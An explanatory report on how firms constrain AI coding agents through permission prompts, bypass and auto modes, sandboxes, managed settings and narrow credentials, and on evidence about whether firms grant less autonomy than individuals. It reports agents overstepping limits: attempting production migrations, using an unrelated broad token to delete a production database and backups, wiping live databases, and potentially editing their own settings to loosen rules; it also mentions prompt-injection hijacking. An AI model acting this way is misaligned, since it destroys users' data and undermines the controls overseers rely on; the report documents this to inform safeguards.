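# How firms limit the autonomy of AI agents, and what those limits change

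## What agents are allowed to do, and who decides

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. A chatbot without tools can only produce text for a person to act on. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person approves, answers or intervenes. The company that sells the agent, the firm that deploys it and the person using it each decide part of this, so the same model can work under different rules in different places.

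The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's describes a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Under either definition, limits matter because agents use tools.

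### Ability and permission

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a request and produces a tool call, which is a response that triggers a tool, for example to run one command or edit one file. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model produces the next call. A limit can apply before the tool runs or restrict what the tool can access while running.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a failing database migration. A migration is a scripted change to a database's structure, such as adding a column to the table of customers. Developers normally try it on a test copy before applying it to the live database, called production. The agent will read the error message, edit the script, run it again, perhaps try something more drastic, and finally apply the result to production. Current models can do all of this, but they are not necessarily allowed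 to.

The central idea of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is that autonomy is a design decision developers can make independently of capability. A crude agent that runs calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before every action. The paper defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If the user is an approver, the migration agent prepares the fix and waits for the user's approval before changing production. If the user is an observer, the agent applies the fix while the user watches and can step in.

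Requiring approval for an action does not make the action itself safer. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect, and they treat reversibility as part of agency. For example, an agent's configuration determines whether a person must approve deleting a table, but whether anyone can recover the table depends on how it was deleted and on the backups.

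Even an agent that is good at its job may need restricting, because it might do something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four ways this could happen. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would have approved. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaving agents includes attempts to run migrations against a production database, which the company attributed to overeagerness. An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared system for a test system. Hostile instructions planted in a file or web page may hijack it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice at the time of writing.

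### The kinds of limit

The simplest limit is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on prompts at least some of the time (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

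An allow rule is a standing setting that lets a type of action go ahead without a prompt. A developer, for example, might write one for the command that runs the project's tests. A broad allow rule, such as one that permits every shell command, leaves few prompts. A deny rule blocks a type of action outright.

Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, so the agent acts without asking. Programmers also call it "yolo mode". In Claude Code, deny rules still apply in this mode, and a few catastrophic deletions, such as wiping the home directory, still trigger a prompt, although a determined user can turn off those prompts too. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments without internet access, and anyone who starts it interactively for the first time must accept responsibility for what follows. The "full access" configuration in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes further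 by removing the sandbox as well as the prompts.

Auto mode is a middle option between asking the user to approve actions and skipping approval altogether. A second AI model, rather than a person, decides whether each risky action may go ahead, and it compares the action with what the user asked for. Claude Code's version of auto mode blocks production migrations by default.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. In the sandbox Anthropic describes for Claude Code, shell commands can write only inside the project's folder and connect only to approved internet domains. The operating system enforces the file limits on every program those commands start. By default, though, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including any file where a developer has left a password.

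Firms can also restrict an agent's network access and its credentials, the passwords and tokens with which it identifies itself to other systems. An agent that holds only the test database's password cannot log in to production, whatever command it tries. The AI Incident Database records a case at the software company PocketOS that shows the risk of leaving broader credentials within an agent's reach. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential error. It found an unrelated token that carried authority over everything the company kept with its cloud provider, and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

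Prompts, deny rules and auto mode can stop an action before it starts. Prompts and auto mode work only if the person or model judging the action recognises the danger, and they don't restrict a command once it is approved. Sandboxes, network restrictions and narrow credentials work even if no person or model recognises the danger. They let the command start but block any part of it that goes out of bounds. They offer no protection within those bounds, so a sandboxed agent can still delete the folder it is working in. Allow rules and bypass mode lift limits rather than impose them.

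A tighter sandbox limits what an agent can affect, but it can also allow the agent more autonomy. Claude Code has a setting under which sandboxed commands run without any prompt, on the reasoning that they can do little harm. Safin and Balta describe a general pattern in which the less an agent can affect, the less often a person needs to check it. For example, an agent that reads new legislation all night and posts summaries can run unsupervised because it cannot alter official records.

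### Who sets the limits

The vendor makes the first decision by setting defaults, which apply to everyone who never changes a setting. Defaults can change quickly. Anthropic's account of building auto mode describes a Claude Code that asks for approval before running commands or changing files, but in current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode. A vendor's rule also cannot suit everybody. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It fails both travellers who book through a small agency and those who never want to share their passport details.

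A firm's administrators can fix managed settings for all users, who cannot override them. Anthropic ranks these settings above every personal or project setting, except where someone has chosen a stricter value. Administrators can use them to forbid bypass mode. OpenAI offers the equivalent for Codex, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced it for Copilot tools in June.

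Users decide whatever the firm leaves open. A power user is an experienced individual who configures an agent personally and grants it wide freedom. Experience seems to encourage this, since Anthropic found, according to The Decoder, that people give Claude Code more autonomy the longer they have used it. Employees who find the firm's settings too strict can also turn to unapproved use, which means using an AI tool for work without the employer's permission. The firm's managed settings don't apply if they use a private account on a private machine.

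All these choices depend on risk tolerance, the expected loss a person or firm will accept in return for a benefit. The expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. Suppose that one migration run in a thousand wipes the live database. A hobbyist who would lose $300 worth of work faces an expected loss of 30 cents per run, while a firm that would lose $3 million faces one of $3,000. If both would accept an expected loss of up to $1 per run, the hobbyist would let the agent proceed and the firm would not. A firm may therefore grant less autonomy than others with the same risk tolerance because it has more to lose.

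### One task on two laptops

The failing migration shows how the limits combine. The hobbyist runs the agent in bypass mode with no sandbox, and a settings file in the project folder contains the live database's password. The company laptop has a setup like the one OpenAI (2026) describes for its own engineers: a mandatory sandbox, a list of approved network destinations with a prompt for unfamiliar ones, and requirements that users cannot override. Suppose this company also gives its agents only the test database's password and allows only an automated release pipeline to change production.

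| Action | Hobbyist, bypass mode | Managed company laptop | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error and the project files | Runs, and picks up the live password | Runs, but a managed rule blocks files that hold passwords | Nothing directly, though a secret may leak |
| Edit the migration script | Runs | Runs, inside the project folder | One file, which version control can restore |
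| Rerun the migration on a test copy | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | A disposable copy |
| Connect to production to compare structures | Runs | Stops; the developer must answer a prompt about the unfamiliar host | Live data, if the command also writes |
| Reset the database and start afresh | Runs on whichever database the settings name | Runs on the test copy only | Hobbyist: all live data. Company: the test copy |
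| Apply the fix to production | Runs | Stops; a colleague must approve the change before the pipeline applies it | Live data, if the script is wrong |

The hobbyist's agent runs without stopping to ask anyone anything. Most of the time this is purely a benefit, because the agent finishes the fix while the hobbyist does something else. The company's agent has to wait for answers from two people. If the developer approves the connection to production without thinking, the agent still has no password for it, so the firm does not lose its data through that one mistake.

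The reset is the step to worry about, and agents do attempt it. Prisma, which makes a database management tool, admits that older versions suggested wiping the whole database whenever they couldn't handle its state, and that people, and later their agents, followed the suggestion. Prisma has since added a guard that blocks a forced reset when it detects that an AI agent is attempting one, until the user explicitly consents. The toolmaker therefore also limits what agents can do, and its guard works even when the agent's own permission prompts are off.

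Reviewing an agent's commands does not catch every mistake. In July 2026 a developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent had emptied the live database of a personal project while repairing its structure. According to the entry in the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* listing, the agent ran a command for comparing two database structures, not the reset command, and supplied the production address where the tool expected a scratch database it could empty. Prisma then dropped all 22 tables. A person asked to approve that command could easily have done so, and a reviewing model would have had to detect that the scratch database was the real one. The mistake would have been harmless if the agent had not had production credentials.

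Working at a company doesn't guarantee the conditions on the right-hand side of the table, either. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how a firm lost data even though its pipeline could run only two safe migration commands. Those restrictions didn't apply to an agent in a one-off developer session, which had inherited the production address from a settings file that was in scope. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case involving an individual engineer, Alexey Grigorev. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real, and Claude Code destroyed a live website and a database holding years of course records.

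Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the autonomy that models could handle but do not get in practice. Security policy, liability and sandboxing may add to this overhang by leading firms to allow their agents less than power users allow theirs. Some claim that people who use agents only under a firm's limits get a false idea of what agents can do, and that the limits mostly move accidents to places where they do not apply, such as personal machines and unapproved use, instead of preventing them. The same caution may also slow the automation of AI research inside the laboratories that build AI.

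## Do firms give agents less autonomy than individuals do?

The claims about false impressions, displaced accidents and slower research all assume that firms allow their agents less autonomy than individual users do. Unlike hobbyists, firms have security departments, which makes the assumption plausible but does not guarantee that it is true. Employees can ignore a security department's rules, and an employee who has worked with an agent all year may configure it as loosely as any hobbyist.

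A good test would compare business accounts with personal ones on the same agent over the same period, among people of similar experience doing similar tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison in 2026. The available evidence is usage data that mix all users together, one set of measurements from companies alone, an index of what agent products can do, and several surveys of firms only.

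### What users of Claude Code allow

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its API, through which customers' own software calls the model. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it measured how long each turn lasted there. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

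The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, and it rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was steady, even when new models came out. Anthropic therefore suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, and infers that models could handle more autonomy than they get.

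Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, which shortens the turn even if the user has granted the same freedom. Approval settings are more direct evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approval, with no person approving actions by hand. For users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. As people gain experience, they seem to stop checking every step in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

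These experienced users, the most permissive group in the data, may well include many employees. Anthropic limited the auto-approval data to people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Some of them will be enthusiasts, but that is the pace of someone who uses the tool for work. Selection could also explain part of the rise in auto-approval, because people who dislike prompts and turn them off early may be the ones who go on to run hundreds of sessions.

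The study does not show whether employees are stricter than private users, because it does not separate the two groups. Its charts cover all interactive use of Claude Code, whoever pays for the account.

It does contain one hint that supports the premise. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that people may have come back from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for "more tightly circumscribed work tasks". But this is only one of its hypotheses, and another could explain the decline on its own. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns also doubled and none of the new users' turns were long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns, and the cut-off would fall without anyone changing their behaviour.

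Even if the holiday explanation is right, it is about people's tasks, not the rules they worked under. Someone who fixes a small bug for an employer gives the agent a short job whether or not the employer has a security policy. The rise also began in the autumn, so hobby projects over Christmas cannot account for all of it. Comparing weekdays with weekends over a whole year would be a better test than looking at a single holiday.

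### Settings in June 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later data from users' settings. As of June, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among active users of the terminal version, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allowed any shell command and another 43% that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is hardly narrower because a Python script can delete files or start other programs.

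The 62% figure counts everyone who has ever done either thing, and a click on "don't ask again" may cover only one kind of command. The 25% figure is better evidence of ordinary practice, but it counts sessions, not people, so someone who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one.

These figures do not separate employees from private users either. But the same article says that Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely, a setting typical of power users. Anthropic tells the story to promote auto mode, and it covers only one firm, but it does show that working for a company doesn't guarantee strict settings.

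Anthropic has also sorted users by how well they know the task. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert.

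This matters for any comparison of firms with individuals. Power users are experienced by definition, whereas a firm may have given the tool to hundreds of people last month. If employees turned out to let their agents do less, the reason could be less experience with the work or the tool rather than a security policy.

Anthropic also inferred each user's occupation where the session gave enough clues, but occupation is a poor guide to whether someone is using the agent for a firm. A lawyer who writes a script for the firm and a lawyer who writes one at home both count under legal occupations. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. It includes firms' automated pipelines, so the study may miss the most autonomous work that firms give to agents.

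### Measurements from companies alone

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* comes closest to a company-only counterpart. Jellyfish, which sells companies software for measuring their engineering teams' productivity, analysed records of companies' Claude Code activity in the spring of 2026.

| | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activity | All interactive users of Claude Code | Companies whose data Jellyfish holds |
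| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Median | About 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes by January | 94 minutes |
| What ends a turn | The agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts | The person's next input, or the end of the session |

Run lengths are poor evidence that firms give agents more autonomy than individuals do, even though the longest runs at companies last twice as long as those of users in general. The company data come from later models, and Jellyfish Research saw the longest turns lengthen for a while after the release of one of them, Claude Opus 4.7. The measured time also includes idle gaps. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated test and release process to finish, and another did little except check on something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also counted automated sessions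 together with interactive ones, which could lengthen the longest runs further. The similar medians mean little too, because Jellyfish's formula gives every run a length of at least one minute.

The data show that some firms let agents run for long periods with little supervision. Agents at these firms work for over an hour between human inputs. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time. These firms are unlikely to be typical, since a company that pays to analyse its use of coding agents is probably keen on them.

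### Agents that firms build for themselves

Many firms also build their own agents, and the usage data for those agents come from the API. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

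The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes classified a tool call as involving a human when none was involved. Anthropic's checks found that it was almost always right when it classified a call as having no human involved. At least about 27% of the tool calls therefore went ahead with no person visibly taking part, though a person may have reviewed some of the results later, outside Anthropic's view, and some of the calls came from tests. People took part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The API serves individual developers as well as large companies, so these figures, like the Claude Code figures, don't isolate firms.

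*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of usage. It documents 30 prominent agents, including 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses automate their workflows, and rates each on Feng and colleagues' scale, from level 1 (user as operator) to level 5 (user as observer). While an employee is designing an agent on one of these platforms, its autonomy is at level 1 or 2. Once the employee deploys it, the agent often works at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a changed database record triggers it, and no person takes part during the task. The index names six products that work this way, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. Ordinary chat assistants stay at levels 1 to 3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message.

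In HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, an agent's actions need human approval by default, but the person who creates the agent can remove that requirement. Agents that start automatically can run in background workflows without approval. The employee makes one decision during set-up, and after that the agent acts every time its trigger fires, perhaps hundreds of times a week.

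By this measure, such an agent has more autonomy than a hobbyist's chat assistant, but it can do much less because its tools mainly access the company's own databases and internal software. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise agents tend to have a narrower range of possible actions. Safin and Balta describe this trade-off, in which an agent that can affect little needs less checking.

The index can't show how common such deployments are, because Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public documentation and rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. Many customers may never set up that version. Some products aimed at individuals are also highly autonomous. Browser agents received the highest ratings in this group. One of them, Perplexity's Comet, works at levels 4 to 5 and proceeds on its own once the user has sent a request.

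### What firms report about themselves

Two large surveys seem to contradict each other about how much freedom firms now give AI agents. The advisory firm HfS Research, in partnership with the IT services company Infosys, surveyed 505 decision-makers at very large companies. It found that 60% of these companies use even their most advanced agents for "simple, rules-based tasks" (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026, *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for the security company Illumio. It found that 70% of them let AI handle decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier.

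Journalists have used the 60% figure as evidence that firms restrict their agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), for example, cites it in an article about companies that limit their agents for fear of rogue behaviour. But HfS asked respondents what their most advanced agents could currently do, not how they limited them. Daher and colleagues added the 29% who chose an agent that executes one task, such as generating a report, to the 31% who chose one that handles multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval, and labelled the total "rules-based". The remaining 40% had agents that at least made decisions based on context, including 13% whose agents set goals and replanned and 7% whose agents coordinated with people or other agents autonomously.

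A company could be in the 60% because its security department forbids anything more ambitious, because it bought a simple product, or because it has no use for a more complex one. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering company QBurst, told Business Standard that most enterprises should choose less capable and cheaper agents for now, and that security was not the only reason. When HfS asked respondents about the biggest barriers to scaling agents, 44% named data and infrastructure that were not ready, 39% cybersecurity, and 18% regulatory, legal or compliance constraints.

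HfS's question about sensitive data is much more directly about permission. 12% of respondents were comfortable trusting agents to access and use such data responsibly. Another 53% allowed access under clear rules for particular uses, 26% allowed limited access with strict oversight, and 8% actively restricted it. So most of these companies limit their agents' use of sensitive data, though most also allow some use.

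Among the 6% of companies that Daher and colleagues class as "pioneering", 59% were comfortable with agents using sensitive data. This is weak evidence that firms relax as they gain experience, as users of Claude Code seem to, because 6% of the sample is only about 30 companies. The finding is also at least partly circular, since the report's description of the pioneering stage includes high comfort with autonomous decisions.

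Each survey's headline suits its sponsor's business. Infosys sells consulting and technology services for the kind of reorganisation that the report recommends, so it gains customers if companies think they are holding agents back. It also used its announcement of the survey to advertise Topaz, its range of AI products. Illumio sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that trouble in one cannot spread to the rest, and it gains customers if companies think they have let agents go too far. *Global study exposes critical gap between cyberattack detection and containment*, an earlier Illumio press release, promotes this business alongside its survey findings. The numbers may still be right, but the sponsors' interests are a good reason to check what the respondents were asked.

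The two results are compatible because HfS measured a level and Illumio measured a change. For example, a company's most advanced agent might process invoices. Last year a clerk confirmed every invoice before the agent passed it on, and this year the agent passes on routine ones by itself. This company would belong both to HfS's 60% and to Illumio's 70%. If both percentages held for the same population of firms, at least 30% of those firms would be in both groups. A company that has dropped one minor approval also counts toward Illumio's 70% just as much as one that has dropped them all.

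The gap between the surveys shrinks further when Illumio asks about specific actions. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 29% of respondents were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. It also reports that 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and that 47% of that group, or about 26% of the whole sample, permitted autonomous AI actions in production. Some of the remaining respondents may permit such actions too. Still, most firms in the supposedly permissive survey had not said they were ready to let AI act alone on changes that could do serious damage.

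Security teams were even more cautious in a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software. Only 14% let AI take remedial action without a person, and 70% required human approval. Executives were more likely than other staff to believe that their AI acted with high autonomy (18% of executives did), so surveys of decision-makers may somewhat overstate agents' freedom.

Firms also appear to be laxer than they believe. TechInformed reports on a survey, done for the security vendor Cequence, of 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. In the Illumio survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that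 firms find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Nandakumara has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Cequence figures are consistent with his account.

Private individuals didn't answer the same questions in any of these surveys, so the results can show that firms are cautious about certain actions, but not that firms are more cautious than a freelancer or hobbyist would be with the same data and systems.

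### Where a gap exists

The clearest gap is in defaults. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to extend the default to them within about a month. On October 22, as it prepared to bring auto mode to most of its other apps, Anthropic was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations.

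This difference is real but limited. It concerns the timing of one vendor's change, and it does not separate firms from individuals, because the change reached organisations on the Team plan at the same time as private users. Firms can also choose more autonomy than the default gives them. Garner Health, a healthcare company, for example, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

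There is much less evidence on settings. Firms can have stricter settings than individuals because an administrator can forbid bypass mode, and individuals have no administrator. But neither of Anthropic's datasets shows how many firms use this power, or whether bypass mode is rarer on business accounts. Anthropic must know which plan an account is on, so it could probably find out. In the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified chat and API conversations by how much autonomy people gave Claude and by whether they were using it for work, education or personal purposes. But work use doesn't always fall under an employer's rules, because freelancers work too and some employees use private accounts. A breakdown of bypass sessions by plan, among users with similar experience, would be far more useful.

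Nobody has shown that employees in general give their agents less autonomy in practice than private users do. The heaviest users of Claude Code are the most permissive, and many of them are probably employees. At some companies, agents run for over an hour with little supervision, and the products that firms use for routine workflows can operate with no person involved.

The evidence that firms give agents less autonomy than individuals do is strongest for particular kinds of work. Large firms are reluctant to give agents broad access to sensitive data, and most are not ready to let them change production systems or access rights unsupervised. They are more willing to let an agent run unattended on a narrow, repetitive task. A power user in bypass mode often gives the agent an open-ended task and access to everything on the laptop. If that contrast is right, firms mainly restrict what agents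 can reach and which consequential actions they can take, and put much looser limits on how long agents can work unsupervised. The evidence can support only this narrower claim, which is an inference from separate sources because no one has measured both groups in the same way.

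## How a firm sets and enforces its limits

A firm limits an agent at several stages. People decide whether to allow it, administrators choose its settings, and sandboxes, network rules and passwords determine what it can reach. Logs record what it did, and employees ask for exceptions when the rules interfere with their work. Different people usually run these stages, so a firm can be strict at one and lax at another.

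### Getting an agent approved

Suppose a developer wants to use a coding agent on a system that holds customer records. The project must first pass a security review. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree that Rafael Cavalcanti, chief data officer at Bradesco, built to sort AI projects before they start. The project's owner says whether it involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk level and the controls it needs.

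Markovic's article covers a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for permission. AWS describes the effect of such policy on AI use as "pushing it underground". Interviews with executives are a poor measure of how common this is, because teams that skip the review have reason to hide it. AWS also earns money when firms run more AI projects, so it has an interest in quicker approvals.

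Firms normally approve or ban agents one product at a time, so they can easily miss some. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* explains that a company can enable Copilot's cloud agent everywhere, nowhere, or only in selected parts of the business, such as certain regions or compliance tiers. GitHub checks the tier only when the administrator sets the policy, so a department that later moves to a stricter tier keeps its agent until somebody notices. Disabling Copilot's agent also leaves third-party agents such as Claude and Codex running on GitHub, because each type has its own policy. Agents inside the code editor VS Code aren't managed through GitHub at all.

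A firm that lets employees build their own agents also has to decide which employees may do so. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) covers shared agents that employees create in ChatGPT Enterprise and run on a schedule or from the chat program Slack. Administrators can separately grant permission to use agents, build them, publish them to colleagues, and publish them with a shared login to other systems.

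### Managed settings

The firm limits the approved coding agent through managed settings, which it installs on the developer's laptop or delivers from a server. In Claude Code, these settings can include deny, ask and allow rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks each tool call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. If a firm allows all commands of the version-control program git but denies "git push", the agent can save changes locally but cannot send them to the shared code.

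Claude Code enforces these rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them. Hostile text in a file may lead the model to attempt a push, but the push still fails. A written instruction such as "never push", by contrast, only influences what the model attempts.

Administrators can forbid auto mode as well as bypass mode. GitHub similarly lets them forbid "allow all" commands, which let Copilot run commands without asking for permission. Developers can then still approve actions one at a time, but they can't turn the prompts off altogether.

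These settings would do little if a project could override them. A project folder can contain its own settings file, which may come from a stranger whose code the developer has just downloaded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore ignores a project file that would start sessions in auto mode or bypass mode. Anthropic's change log shows that the company was still closing similar gaps in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, it stopped project settings from widening or turning off a sandbox that an administrator requires. On October 30, it made Claude's file tools ask for approval before editing the laptop's copy of settings that the firm delivers from a server, since an agent could otherwise loosen its own rules.

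Rules about commands also restrict an agent less than they appear to. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a file of passwords stops Claude's own file tools and familiar commands for displaying files, but does not stop a Python script that opens the file. A firm that wants to keep a file secret from every program on the laptop needs a sandbox. An allow rule can permit far more than the administrator intended. Some programs start other programs inside a prepared environment, and a rule that allows everything run through such a program also allows a command that deletes the whole project.

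### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

The sandbox takes more upkeep than a list of rules. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because someone must configure each new capability. For instance, if the developer's project starts using a software library from a new site, the agent can't download it until someone adds the site to the approved list.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Agents reach many other systems through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data, and these connectors need their own limits. The payroll software company Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools. GitHub lets firms publish a list of approved MCP servers for Copilot on developers' machines, but the list does not apply to Copilot's cloud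 agents.

A firm must then choose whose credentials the agent uses. An agent that uses the developer's login can reach only what the developer can reach, and every action appears under the developer's name. This doesn't always work for shared agents. OpenAI explains that Slack cannot pause a run for each person to log in, so a workspace agent there generally uses a shared login or one that its builder set up. An employee who isn't allowed to open a salary folder could then get its contents by asking an agent whose login has access.

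OpenAI lets administrators remove an action from all agents or limit the values it accepts, for example so that agents can send email only to addresses inside the company. Actions that change something need human approval by default, but an agent's builder can alter this. The administrator's limits are therefore firmer than the approval step, which depends on the builder's judgement.

Official guidance also focuses on access. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, includes a rule of least privilege, which grants only the access that an assigned task requires. The rule covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes agents well. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models do not enforce a boundary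 between instructions and data. It advised designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. For example, an agent that reads emails from strangers should not also hold a password to the payroll system.

Markovic reports that AWS gives firms similar advice. It recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". It also recommends requiring human approval at first, expanding an agent's autonomy once the agent has proved reliable, and keeping the option of narrowing that autonomy again.

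### Logs and exceptions

Logs rarely stop an accident, because events can take too long to appear in them. OpenAI aims to get 99% of events into its compliance logs within 30 minutes. That is quick enough for an investigation but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS. GitHub's control panel lists agent sessions from the past 24 hours, and firms that want longer records have to send the audit log elsewhere.

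Logs help a firm decide what to allow next. Since October 15, the records that Claude Code can send to a firm's monitoring system have included the permission mode in use and the decisions of auto mode's reviewing model (Anthropic's change log). A security team can use them to see how often its developers use bypass mode and which harmless actions auto mode keeps blocking. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 5 list further controls for Enterprise customers, including a security centre and centralised management.

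If the rules block something the developer needs, the firm can make an exception by adding an allow rule or an approved network destination. With auto mode, Anthropic suggests also telling the reviewing model which code repositories, storage areas and internet domains the firm trusts, so that the model stops blocking routine internal work. These exceptions remain in force after the task that prompted them is over.

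An exception that seems small can remove much of a sandbox's protection. On Linux, the browser Chromium and some container tools, which run programs in isolated packages, need a system feature that Claude Code's sandbox normally blocks. Anthropic added a setting in October that allows it, but warns that commands can then get around the sandbox's file protections. A developer who asks for this exception probably just wants to run browser tests, so the administrator has to recognise how much protection it removes.

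Many employees have little official guidance. A survey commissioned by AWS found that only 24% of European businesses had a documented approach to responsible AI use. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. The developers described precautions they had invented themselves, such as restricting the agent's permissions, keeping templates for security-minded prompts, and asking the AI about remaining security problems once the code worked.

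Bappy and colleagues found that the precautions worked when people used them, but no formal guidance covered them, so their use depended on individual initiative. Even developers who had just explained a type of vulnerability in the interview left security out of their first prompt in the coding task. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through acquaintances and did not record employers, so the study can't show how many firms leave their developers without guidance. The researchers also concluded that tools did not support these precautions, which is doubtful for permissions because coding agents have settings for restricting them. It is more likely that developers lacked guidance from their employers.

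The study suggests that limits can vary within a firm. Where the employer has no rule, two of its developers may give the same agent very different amounts of freedom, and the more cautious one may be stricter than any security department would require.

### The change of default in Claude Code

Anthropic's introduction of auto mode is the clearest case of a formal difference between firms and individuals. Anthropic launched the feature in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, offers Team customers a research preview, with Enterprise customers to follow "in the coming days". The delay was longer when auto mode later became the default.

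| Date in 2026 | How new Claude Code sessions start if nobody has chosen a mode |
|---|---|
| August 14 | In auto mode on individual and Team plans; in Manual mode on Enterprise plans, the API and cloud providers |
| September 25 | In auto mode through outside cloud providers too |
| September 28 | In auto mode on every plan and provider |
| October 16 | Sessions with a person present: no change. Unattended runs: in Manual mode |

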